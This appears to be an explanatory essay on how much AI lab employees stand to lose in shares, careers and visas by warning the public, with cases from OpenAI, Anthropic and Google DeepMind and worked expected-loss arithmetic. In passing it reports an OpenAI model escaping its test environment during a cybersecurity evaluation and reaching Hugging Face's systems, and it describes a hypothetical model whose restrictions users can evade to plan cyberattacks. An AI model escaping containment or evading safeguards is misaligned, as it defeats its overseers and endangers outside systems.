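# How much AI lab employees must sacrifice to warn the public: equity, careers and visas

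## What it means for an AI employee to owe the public a warning

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. Their employees find out what a new system can do, and how well its safeguards work, before anyone outside does. Sometimes what they find alarms them. An employee who then warns the public can lose company shares worth millions of dollars, a career in the industry or, if their visa depends on the job, the right to stay in the country. How much of that loss is an employee morally obliged to accept?

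Whistleblower law limits what an employer may do to someone who speaks out, but it leaves open whether she ought to have spoken.

### Warning and whistleblowing

A duty to warn is a moral obligation to tell people at risk about a serious danger one knows of, or to tell someone who can act for them. A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses wrongdoing or danger there to someone able to do something about it. Writers disagree about whether internal reports count as whistleblowing. On the textbook definition in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, a whistleblower contacts a party that he or she has no authority to contact, so a call to the company's own hotline would not count. Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle?* (2024) uses a broader definition that includes reports to hotlines, outside auditors and regulators. The broader definition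 suits AI companies better, since a worried engineer will normally raise concerns internally first. Both definitions concern wrongdoing, but an AI employee may know of a danger that nobody did anything wrong to create, so the definition used here also includes danger.

The duty to warn the public and the act of whistleblowing do not always overlap. An employee who reports a manager's padded expenses is a whistleblower, but she has not warned anyone of danger. An employee who resigns and says that AI frightens her may be giving a sincere warning without disclosing anything outsiders did not already know.

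Depending on the case, a duty to warn might require an employee to raise the concern with a manager or the board, tell a regulator or another government body, speak in public while trying to keep her job, or resign and publish her reasons. Complaining internally usually requires the least sacrifice, and it reaches people who can halt a release the same day, though they may be the people who approved it. A confidential report to government reaches someone independent, but it helps only if an agency has the power and expertise to act on it. A public statement reaches the most people and gives the employer the most cause for anger. Resigning shows that the employee is serious, because she has given up her job, but it also ends her access to whatever the company does next. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel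 Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned to stay free to speak.

Someone who says AI employees "must speak out" could mean any of these. Few people would deny that employees have a duty to tell their manager about a grave danger. People mostly disagree about whether employees have a duty to speak publicly or resign.

### Why insiders in particular

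In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case that the public depends on insiders. They argued that AI companies held a great deal of non-public information about what their systems could do, how adequate the protective measures were and how large the risks were, but had only weak obligations to share any of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Without effective oversight, they wrote, current and former employees were among the few people able to hold the companies to account. They listed risks of entrenched inequality, manipulation and misinformation, and a loss of control over autonomous systems that could end in human extinction, and said the companies themselves had acknowledged these risks.

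*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) argues that often the only people who can identify a model's risks are those who helped to create it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index that graded 14 major developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about the measures taken against them. The index is two years old and covers only what developers publish, so it cannot show how much of the missing information was alarming, but it does show that outsiders in 2024 had little information about these risks and measures. Insiders matter even where regulators are strong. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012 (Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

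Knowing about a grave danger does not by itself create a duty to warn, so arguments for one usually rely on an analogy with rescue. In Peter Singer's famous example from 1972, a child is drowning in a pond and you can wade in and save it, only muddying your clothes. Nearly everyone agrees that you must. People are much less sure that you must give an equivalent sum to famine relief. Thomas Hurka's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists differences that might explain this: the child is close by, you can see who needs you, and nobody else can help. Some philosophers take these as signs of a special duty of rescue, stronger than the general duty to do good, while Singer and others think that none of them matters.

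Like a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond, an AI insider may be one of very few people in a position to help. But the people at risk are strangers nobody can identify, as with famine relief, and her case also differs in that the harm may never come and the warning may achieve nothing. The pond analogy is strongest when hardly anyone else knows of the danger. It is weaker if forty colleagues saw the same test result, because each of them can wait for the others to act.

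### The letter of June 2024

Thirteen current and former employees signed the letter, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. Six of the eight former employees gave their names. Of the five current employees, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name, while the other four, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the fear of retaliation that the signatories described.

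According to Bullock and Arnold, news broke in May 2024, the month before the letter, that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad promises of silence or lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. The promises included a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising OpenAI even over facts already public. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the terms. The letter's signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", except to the very companies that might be failing to deal with them.

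They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. to make or enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits;
2. to set up a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
3. to let employees raise concerns with the public too, so long as trade secrets stay protected;
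4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the fourth request, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they said, employees should remain free to go to the public. The first request covers vested benefits but does not mention unvested equity, the shares a company has promised to employees only if they stay, and this gap matters for anyone who joined recently.

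The signatories claimed a right to warn, which is weaker than a duty. If employees have only a right, companies do wrong by punishing them for warning the public, but an employee who keeps quiet does nothing wrong. A duty would require her to speak. One can consistently support all four requests and deny that anyone must ever make use of them.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits badly

Most whistleblower statutes protect people who report lawbreaking. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a company could break its own safety policy by releasing a model, and put others at obvious risk, without violating any statute. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that trains a record-beating model. A routine internal test shows that, with some effort, users can get round its restrictions and have it plan and carry out cyberattacks that cripple infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars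 in damage. Under pressure from rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, misreports the test results in public and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but nobody could be confident beforehand that the release was illegal. An employee fired for confidentially reporting the results to a government agency might have no legal remedy.

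Something close to this happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether an employee who had foreseen the danger and told the government would have been protected.

Some laws protect warnings about dangers that break no law, but coverage is uneven. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and railroad workers may report hazardous conditions. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states, which otherwise protect only reports of illegality; the Institute for Law & AI also cites an Illinois statute. California's recent AI law, SB 53, protects safety disclosures only where the risk reaches more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1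 billion in damage. A warning about the model in Bullock and Arnold's example, which involves damage in the tens of millions, would not qualify unless the infrastructure failure also killed or injured more than 50 people. Late amendments to SB 53 also narrowed which employees qualify, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI companies. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried in late September 2026 to speed it through the Senate, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Bullock and Arnold read it as covering reports made inside the company or to government officials, and probably not disclosures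 to the press, so an employee who spoke in public would still do so at her own risk.

### Three employees

Three invented people make the sacrifices easier to compare. They all work at the company in Bullock and Arnold's example and have seen the same test results.

- The veteran is a US citizen with $5 million in shares that he can sell and another $3 million unvested.
- The newcomer is a citizen with $100,000 in savings and $2 million in unvested shares. Her first vesting date, the day on which the first of those shares become hers, is two months away.
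- The visa holder has the newcomer's finances. He is in the United States on an H-1B, a temporary work visa that an employer sponsors, and he has a spouse and a child.

If the company dismisses all three tomorrow, the veteran loses the most money but remains rich. The newcomer loses twenty times her savings, though she never held any of that money. The visa holder loses as much as the newcomer, and his family may also have to leave the country. AIWI, a group that has proposed amendments to the pending federal bill, points out that the bill's protections do not cover visa status.

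### Required, optional, and wrong but excused

Moral philosophers long classed acts as obligatory, forbidden or merely permitted. In 1958 J. O. Urmson argued that when a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, his act fits none of these categories. It would be absurd to call the act merely permitted, and just as odd to tell a soldier who stays put that he has failed in his duty. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning good to do but not required. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether whistleblowing is supererogatory too, given that employers demote, bully and fire whistleblowers, some of whom go to prison.

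The suggestion is plausible because of what the employees stand to lose. John Rawls, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), describes supererogatory acts as ones that morality would normally require "were it not for the loss or risk involved for the agent himself". On this view there is a cost threshold, a level of personal loss above which an otherwise required act becomes optional. If the three employees could tell the government about the cyberattack results without losing anything, they would all have to do it. How much each would have to lose before being released from that duty is an open question.

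Suppose the visa holder keeps quiet. A friend could defend him by arguing that the warning was optional, given how much he would have had to sacrifice, so he did nothing wrong. Or the friend could argue that he should have spoken but nobody should blame him, because fear for a spouse and child would have silenced almost anyone. This second defence is an excuse, a reason not to blame someone for an act that was still wrong. The difference matters if he asks for advice before deciding. If the warning is optional, an honest friend can tell him to do as he likes, but if silence would be wrong, even forgivably, the friend has to tell him to speak. Someone who has done an excusable wrong may also have something to make up for, perhaps by speaking once his family is safe.

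Some philosophers deny that there are acts that are good but not required. They argue that there is conclusive reason to do the best act available, so doing anything less is wrong. On their view, the only defence a visa holder could have for staying silent is an excuse. Philosophers who accept that some good acts are optional have to explain why people who run great risks for others so often say they only did what they had to. The usual answer is that these people, if asked, would not expect everyone else to do the same. A whistleblower's statement that she had no choice is therefore weak evidence of what her colleagues owe.

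A warning must also be permissible before it can be a duty. Boot notes that many people think whistleblowing needs justifying. An employee's duty to warn does not cover handing a rival the company's technical secrets along with the test results, because that would harm legitimate interests without improving safety.

### What "too demanding" means

The demandingness of a moral requirement is how much a person must sacrifice to meet it. The demandingness objection holds that a moral theory is mistaken if it requires too much sacrifice. It is usually raised against consequentialism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best results overall, counting everyone equally. Hurka explains that this view requires you to give up your life whenever doing so would save two strangers. If a warning had even a modest chance of preventing a catastrophe, a consequentialist would probably tell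 the visa holder, without much hesitation, to risk deportation.

People who object that a duty to warn is too demanding count only the burden on the person who has the duty. If the newcomer may keep quiet and strangers suffer for it, they don't count that suffering as a reason to call her permission too demanding. Critics find this suspicious, and some have argued that people who plead for such permissions are merely defending their privileges. That charge has some force when the employee holds $3 million in AI shares. But an objector can accept that the strangers matter and still hold that there is a limit to what they can demand of one person.

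Duties not to do something can also require sacrifice. Hurka writes that if you can only secure a financial benefit by lying, you must forgo it. Suppose the newcomer's manager asks her to draft the public statement that misreports the test results. Refusing could cost her the same $2 million that a warning would, but losing her shares is a much weaker excuse for lying than for staying silent. Even an employee who can plausibly claim that morality does not require her to warn the public may have no such defence for helping the company deceive it.

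A cost threshold for the duty to warn also has to specify whether it measures the money an employee loses or the money they have left. The veteran would lose more than the newcomer, so a threshold of $2.5 million in losses would excuse him but still require her to speak. But he would have $5 million in the bank afterwards, so if the threshold measured what each has left, he would have the weakest claim to stay silent.

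## How speaking out can cost an employee shares worth millions

A company that fires the veteran can take back his $5 million in vested shares only if a contract allows it. OpenAI had such a contract until 2024.

### From grant to cash

AI companies pay much of their employees' wages in equity, a claim on the company's value. Getahun, in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, describes OpenAI's package around 2024 as a flat salary of $300,000 plus a yearly grant of around $500,000 in profit participation units, a type of equity. Staff therefore could not yet spend more than three fifths of their pay. The equity turns into cash slowly, and at each stage someone who leaves or angers the company can lose something.

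A new employee first receives a grant, in which the company promises her a number of shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price. An option is worth the difference between that price and what the share would sell for, which is why early hires do so well. Options that Anthropic granted through 2023 had an average purchase price of 52 cents a share, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*, and the company listed at $83. On the day of the grant, though, the employee owns nothing she could keep if she left.

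She then has to stay until her equity vests. The first part vests only after a set period, six months at Anthropic, and someone who quits or loses her job a week before that leaves with none. The rest vests in instalments, typically over several years. Companies usually also add new grants for people they want to keep, so even a long-serving employee has unvested shares. That is why the veteran still has $3 million to lose. People who leave with vested options often have only a few months to buy the shares at the fixed price.

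Even vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash, because they don't trade on a stock market. Employees wait for a tender offer, in which investors or the company itself buy their shares at a set price. The company arranges the sale and decides who may take part. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 OpenAI was opening its tender offer to current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years. About 600 people sold shares in OpenAI's October 2025 sale, for an average of $11 million each, and up to 75 of them reached the $30 million limit, according to The American Bazaar. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) puts the total that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out by June 2026 at $14 billion. Two months later, OpenAI bought nearly $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд*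 (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

After a company lists on a stock exchange, a lock-up agreement normally stops insiders from selling their shares for three to six months. Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, chose looser and more unusual terms. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first set of results, early in 2027. After that they must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, with a 60-day wait for many of them. An employee with $5 million in vested shares could have sold $500,000 on the first day, can sell $1.75 million after the results, and must use a trading plan for the remaining $2.75 million. The release dates in the prospectus also cover former employees, according to Financial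 Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, so leaving does not by itself change when someone can sell.

The trading plans make it harder to give a warning without losing money. An employee who learns of an alarming test result cannot quickly sell her shares before she speaks, and if she did, she would risk being accused of insider trading. So she still holds the shares when she speaks, and if she persuades a regulator to halt a release, they will probably fall in value. A successful warning can therefore cost her a good deal of money even if nobody retaliates.

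Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, told former colleagues on X that AI companies were overvalued and that they should sell their shares if they could, since the price might plausibly halve. The warning went against his own financial interest. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I’m just stuck’* that Ho had about $700,000 in vested shares, a large part of his net worth, and no right to sell them until OpenAI had listed and its lock-up had ended. Ho was warning colleagues about a share price, which is a much smaller matter than a dangerous model, and nobody reported that OpenAI punished him. But his case shows that an employee may not be able to spend the value of vested shares, because his money still depended on what the company did next.

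### What the shares were worth in November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November at an offer price of $83. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, a fall of 13% in one day. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports from the company's registration forms that employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other equity awards. At $83 a share, these were worth about $232 billion, an average of $44 million for each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees.

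Few employees hold anything like the average. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that about 600 employees held more than $100 million, as many as 2,800 more than $10 million, and about 5,100, or 96% of the staff, more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, counted only vested equity, at a somewhat lower valuation, and estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees had $1 million or more before tax. Both firms used models because the filing does not disclose what each person holds. If both are roughly right, a couple of thousand of Anthropic's new millionaires had not yet vested their first million and could still lose most of it by leaving.

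According to the filing, as reported by IBTimes Australia, holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested. The other $46 billion goes only to people who stay. That averages about $8.7 million for each of 5,300 employees, leaving out other awards and the rise in the share price since then, though early hires skew the average. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said that Anthropic had lost very few employees and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. His explanation is hard to doubt, although his firm makes its money from such shares.

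Some of these people intend to give much of the money away, so part of the loss would fall on charities. Anthropic matches pledges of vested shares. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of theirs for a three-to-one match, and later hires up to a quarter for a one-to-one match. If an early employee loses a share she meant to pledge, the charity loses that share and the three Anthropic would have added.

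OpenAI was worth $852 billion in its March 2026 funding round and $1.25 trillion in a new round that it began to close in November, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that its stock pay came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The company has put off going public until 2027, citing its work on safety, according to *OpenAI shifts valuation to $1.25 trillion as funding talks near final stage* (Ghaffary and Torrence, 2026). Until it lists, its staff and former staff mostly depend on the company for permission to sell their shares. A critic with vested OpenAI shares is therefore more exposed than one with the same amount of vested Anthropic shares.

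### OpenAI's exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and spent two years on its governance and safety teams, working mainly on forecasting. In April 2024 he announced his resignation on LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use. He did not mention that he had refused to sign a departure agreement with OpenAI.

According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, besides the ban on criticism, people who signed promised never to do anything that might harm OpenAI's finances or reputation, and never to reveal that the agreement existed. They risked losing their vested equity if they broke those promises, just as they did if they refused to sign. OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017. The terms stayed hidden because, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out, everyone before Kokotajlo had signed and could no longer talk about the agreement.

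In May a LessWrong user, simeon_c, suggested that donors might repay some of what Kokotajlo had probably lost, and asked him how much it was. Kokotajlo replied on 11 May that the equity was hard to value but had probably been about 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another user that this left the family with about 15% of what it had before, and added that they were doing fine. News outlets later estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, which by his percentage would have left the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000.

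Refusing spared him further confidentiality obligations, but he was still bound by those he had accepted on joining. He wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, that he was not yet sure what he would want to say, and that media attention scared him a bit. So he put most of his family's wealth at risk to keep the option of giving a warning, before he had decided to give one. Commenters debated whether it was worth it, and one asked whether the freedom to speak did more good than giving the money away would have.

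On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms of the agreement in Vox. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would drop the clause. He said he had not known about it and should have.

Documents that Vox published the following Wednesday made that hard to believe. One was a set of incorporation papers, dated April 2023 and signed by Altman, for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Piper found several passages in it that gave the company almost arbitrary power over people's shares, Business Insider reported. Vox also reported that when one former employee declined to sign and took legal advice, OpenAI stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and said instead that it could prevent him from selling it. The new threat was milder on paper, but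 shares he could never sell would be worth very little to him.

OpenAI then backed down and told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from it, unless the promise was mutual. AIWI reports that five people have since said publicly that OpenAI released them, while more than 500 may have signed. Anthropic, whose severance agreements had contained similar terms, began removing them that June and said it would not enforce the old ones.

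According to OpenAI, Kokotajlo lost none of his vested equity. He did lose his salary and unvested equity by resigning, but he would have lost those even if he had signed. When he refused, he had no reason to expect a reversal, and in his comment of 11 May he wrote of "the equity I gave up". Many accounts still say he gave up $2 million, which accurately describes his choice but not the outcome. That figure also understates what was at stake, since OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $1.25 trillion in November 2026, and anyone whose units the company had cancelled would have missed that gain.

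Altman's point that OpenAI never used the clause is not very reassuring, because a company has almost nobody to punish if nearly everyone signs. The threat affected the people who stayed silent, and nobody can know how many of them had something worth saying.

### Coxon's two months

Jacob Coxon gave up shares in a different way. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic because he thought that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, put beating their rivals ahead of safety. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that some people building AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

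He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and Mills (2026), who interviewed him the next day for *Scoop*, reports that he needed six for his first shares to vest. Mills gives no figure for the grant, but two more months would have taken him to early November, shortly before the company listed. He still had his equity in OpenAI.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, saying that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing their models. Unlike the employees in Bullock and Arnold's example, who know that the company has misreported a test result, Coxon had a forecast and an insider's view of how hard the models were becoming to monitor. He was giving the public his judgment and did not claim to be exposing anything Anthropic had hidden.

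He said he no longer had anything to gain from a high valuation for Anthropic, which may make him easier to believe. He still owned part of OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, which a cynic could hold against him, but he had accused OpenAI of the same recklessness and would lose money if people took him seriously.

Kokotajlo risked shares he had already earned by refusing to promise to keep quiet, and he could have protected them by signing. Coxon gave up shares he had not yet earned when he left, and he would have lost just as much if he had left without speaking out. Whether losing money one has not yet earned counts as a sacrifice is disputed, but only Coxon's loss turned out to be permanent.

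Coxon spoke out in September. If he had stayed until November, he could have collected his first shares and then posted the same words. His warning was about the rest of the decade, so a two-month delay would probably have made little difference to the public. But he would have spent those months helping to build systems that he thought might kill people, and he may well have found that intolerable. Waiting for a vesting date is much harder to defend when an employee knows that a dangerous model goes on sale next week.

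### The lifelong clause at Google DeepMind

On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries, and that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist there who had quit earlier that month for similar reasons, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it banned any criticism forever and made no exception for disclosures that British law protects. He said he had raised this formally with the company in September and nothing had changed.

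Other employees checked their contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". One of them told the Washington Post that the public deserved to know about harms from AI and often had no other way to find out (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

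Google replied twice. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had changed its terms for new hires so that the ban on disparaging the company ends when they leave. Neither reply changes existing employees' contracts, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* points out, and as of early November those contracts still contained the lifelong ban.

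British law already limits the clause, because section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in a worker's agreement so far as it would stop a protected disclosure. To qualify, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of a list of failures, such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. An engineer who reports a dangerous model would have a good chance of meeting this test, but one who says, as Coxon did, that the whole industry is going too fast might not. The law would not clearly cover Liguori's objection to military contracts either, unless she could point to a failure on the list.

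OpenAI's old agreement put critics' shares at risk, but none of the people quoted described such a threat from the DeepMind clause. The danger for DeepMind staff is a lawsuit, which looks unlikely after 30 October. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause at all and concluded that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". But the ban lasts for life, and the promise not to sue is easier to withdraw than a contract term. OpenAI went further in 2024, when it released most former staff from promises they had already made.

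Most other companies have made fewer commitments than Google. In January 2026 the FLI AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on their safety practices, scored them on whether they state that such agreements cannot stop an employee from raising safety concerns. AIWI reports that Anthropic got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google got 7 each, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers got 0 because they had disclosed no such protection.

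### Working out the expected loss

An employee deciding whether to speak does not know whether the company will retaliate, so she has to weigh each loss by its probability. Call her unvested equity U and her vested equity V. Let p be the chance that speaking out ends her employment, whether by resignation or dismissal, and q the chance that the company cancels her vested shares or stops her from selling them. Then:

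expected loss = (U × p) + (V × q)

For the veteran, U is $3 million and V is $5 million, and for the newcomer, U is $2 million and V is zero. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the sum changes.

| What the employee does | p | q | Veteran's expected loss | Newcomer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports confidentially to the government | 10% | 1% | $350,000 | $200,000 |
| Criticises the company in public and tries to stay | 50% | 2% | $1.6 million | $1 million |
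| Resigns in public | 100% | 2% | $3.1 million | $2 million |
| Resigns and refuses exit papers like OpenAI's of 2024 | 100% | 30% | $4.5 million | $2 million |

The veteran's expected loss is larger in every row. In the last row, the threat to vested shares adds $1.4 million to his expected loss and nothing to hers, because she has no vested shares. Exit papers like OpenAI's therefore put the most pressure on the longest-serving employees.

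These figures are somewhat too high, because people also leave AI companies for other reasons and only the extra risk from speaking out counts. If the newcomer had a 10% chance of leaving before her shares vested anyway, and public criticism raises it to 50%, the expected cost of speaking out is 40% of $2 million, or $800,000. Tax would reduce all these sums further.

Dollars are also a poor measure of how much a loss hurts. Most people would rather lose $1 million out of $10 million than $90,000 out of $100,000. A common way to capture this is to measure wealth on a logarithmic scale, where falling from $8 million to $4 million is as bad as falling from $80,000 to $40,000. A person's loss is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their wealth before to their wealth after, so every halving scores 0.69.

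If the company dismisses the veteran and he keeps his vested shares, his wealth falls from $8 million to $5 million. That scores ln(8/5), or 0.47, about two thirds of a halving. The newcomer's wealth falls from $2.1 million to $100,000, which scores ln(21), or 3.04, more than four halvings. She loses $1 million less than he does, but her score is more than six times his. If OpenAI had carried out its threat, Kokotajlo's wealth would have fallen to 15 percent of its earlier level, a score of 1.90, between the other two.

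If the company can cancel vested shares, the veteran loses much more than the newcomer. Suppose he has $100,000 in the bank and the company takes all his shares. His wealth falls from $8.1 million to $100,000, a loss of 4.39 in log wealth. A rich employee is financially secure only if the company cannot take what he has already earned.

The newcomer's loss of 3.04 depends heavily on the baseline used to measure it. She has $100,000 both before and after she speaks, so she has lost none of her current wealth, but she has lost nearly everything she expected to have. The choice of baseline matters far more than the odds of receiving the $2 million. Even if she counts on only $1.5 million, her loss relative to what she expected is still ln(16), or 2.77.

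Her loss also depends heavily on timing. Suppose her $2 million vests evenly over four years, with the first eighth arriving in two months. If she waits for it and then speaks, she keeps $250,000 and ends up with $350,000, and her loss drops from 3.04 to 1.79. On this scale, waiting reduces her loss by more than the veteran would lose by being fired. An employee in her position has a strong reason to tell herself that the warning can wait.

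This comparison leaves out what the two employees can still earn. If each can expect another $3 million in pay over the rest of their careers, and we count that as wealth, the veteran's loss on dismissal is ln(11/8), or 0.32, and the newcomer's is ln(5.1/3.1), or 0.50. The gap between them nearly closes, but only if someone will still hire the newcomer.

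## Dismissal and blacklisting, and what law and compensation repair

If a warning shut the newcomer out of the AI industry and cut her future pay from $3 million to $1 million, her loss in log wealth would triple, from 0.50 to 1.53. Researchers have studied for decades how whistleblowers fare in other industries, but they have barely begun to study those in AI.

### How often whistleblowers suffer

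The bleakest figures come from *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (1999), a nationwide American study by Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe that combined a survey with long interviews. Of their whistleblowers, 69% said they had lost their jobs or had to retire, and 64% said they had been blacklisted, meaning that other employers in their field refused to hire them because they had spoken out. Managers retaliated most severely when the misconduct was part of how the organisation made its money, so employees who warn about their company's main product may face especially harsh treatment. These figures depend on what the whistleblowers believed, and rejected applicants rarely learn why a company turned them down.

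For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales collected 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees accounted for about 17% of detections. Of the employees whose names were public, 82% lost their jobs, quit under duress or ended up with significantly different responsibilities. Starting from frauds gives a more systematic sample than starting from whistleblowers, but the 82% describes a few dozen people at most, and a change of responsibilities is much milder than dismissal.

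The study closest to the AI case is Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026), written to help governments design an office to receive tips about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and spent 90 minutes to three hours on each. The cases run from 1978 to 2020, so none comes from a present-day AI lab. They give ranges because the sources sometimes left a point unclear.

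| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Some form of retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

Dismissal is much rarer in these thirty cases than in the 1999 study, and a fair number of people came out ahead. One was Erin Brockovich, who earned $2.5 million from the case that made her famous, but she never worked for the company she exposed, so her outcome is a poor guide to an employee's prospects. With only thirty cases, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way on the retaliation figure.

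### Why known cases mislead

Researchers can only study whistleblowers they have heard of, and those who were punished are more likely to become known. Suppose 1,000 employees report a danger and their employers punish 200 of them. If 30% of the punished go public, perhaps because they sue, and only 5% of the others do, the public hears of 60 people who were punished and 40 who were not. A study of the known cases would find a retaliation rate of 60%, three times the true rate of 20%. I have invented these numbers, but the bias does not need to be extreme to produce a figure like Beri and Baker's.

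Surveys that start from the whole workforce avoid this problem, and they find less retaliation. When the US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed federal employees in 2010, about a third of those who had been identified as the source of a report said they had faced reprisals or threats of reprisal. Federal employees have stronger job protection than most private ones, so the rate at a private company could well be higher.

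Known cases can also leave out people who suffered. Beri and Baker point out that their sample contains only successful tips. A list of notable whistleblowers would omit someone who was fired after a report that nobody believed, and someone who took a settlement and promised to say nothing.

Which figures apply to an AI employee also depends on how she plans to report. The survey of federal employees is probably the better guide if she is considering a confidential report to her manager. If she means to accuse a famous company publicly under her own name, she should expect something closer to the higher figures from the notable cases.

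### What has happened at AI companies

The dismissals at AI companies are hard to classify, because the company and the employee nearly always disagree about the reason.

In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of the product policy team, which wrote the rules for how people could use the company's products. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, she had told colleagues that she opposed a plan to let ChatGPT hold sexually explicit conversations, and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation material, and for keeping adult content away from teenagers, were too weak. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". Thubron's *OpenAI executive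 who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* (2026) adds that the complaint came from a male colleague and that an advisory council on wellbeing had also asked the company to reconsider the release.

Both articles rely on the same Wall Street Journal report, and neither contains evidence that would establish why OpenAI fired her. The timing looks bad for the company, but a manager can oppose a product and also mistreat a colleague. She had raised her objections internally, so if OpenAI did fire her for them, even the mildest kind of warning carries some risk.

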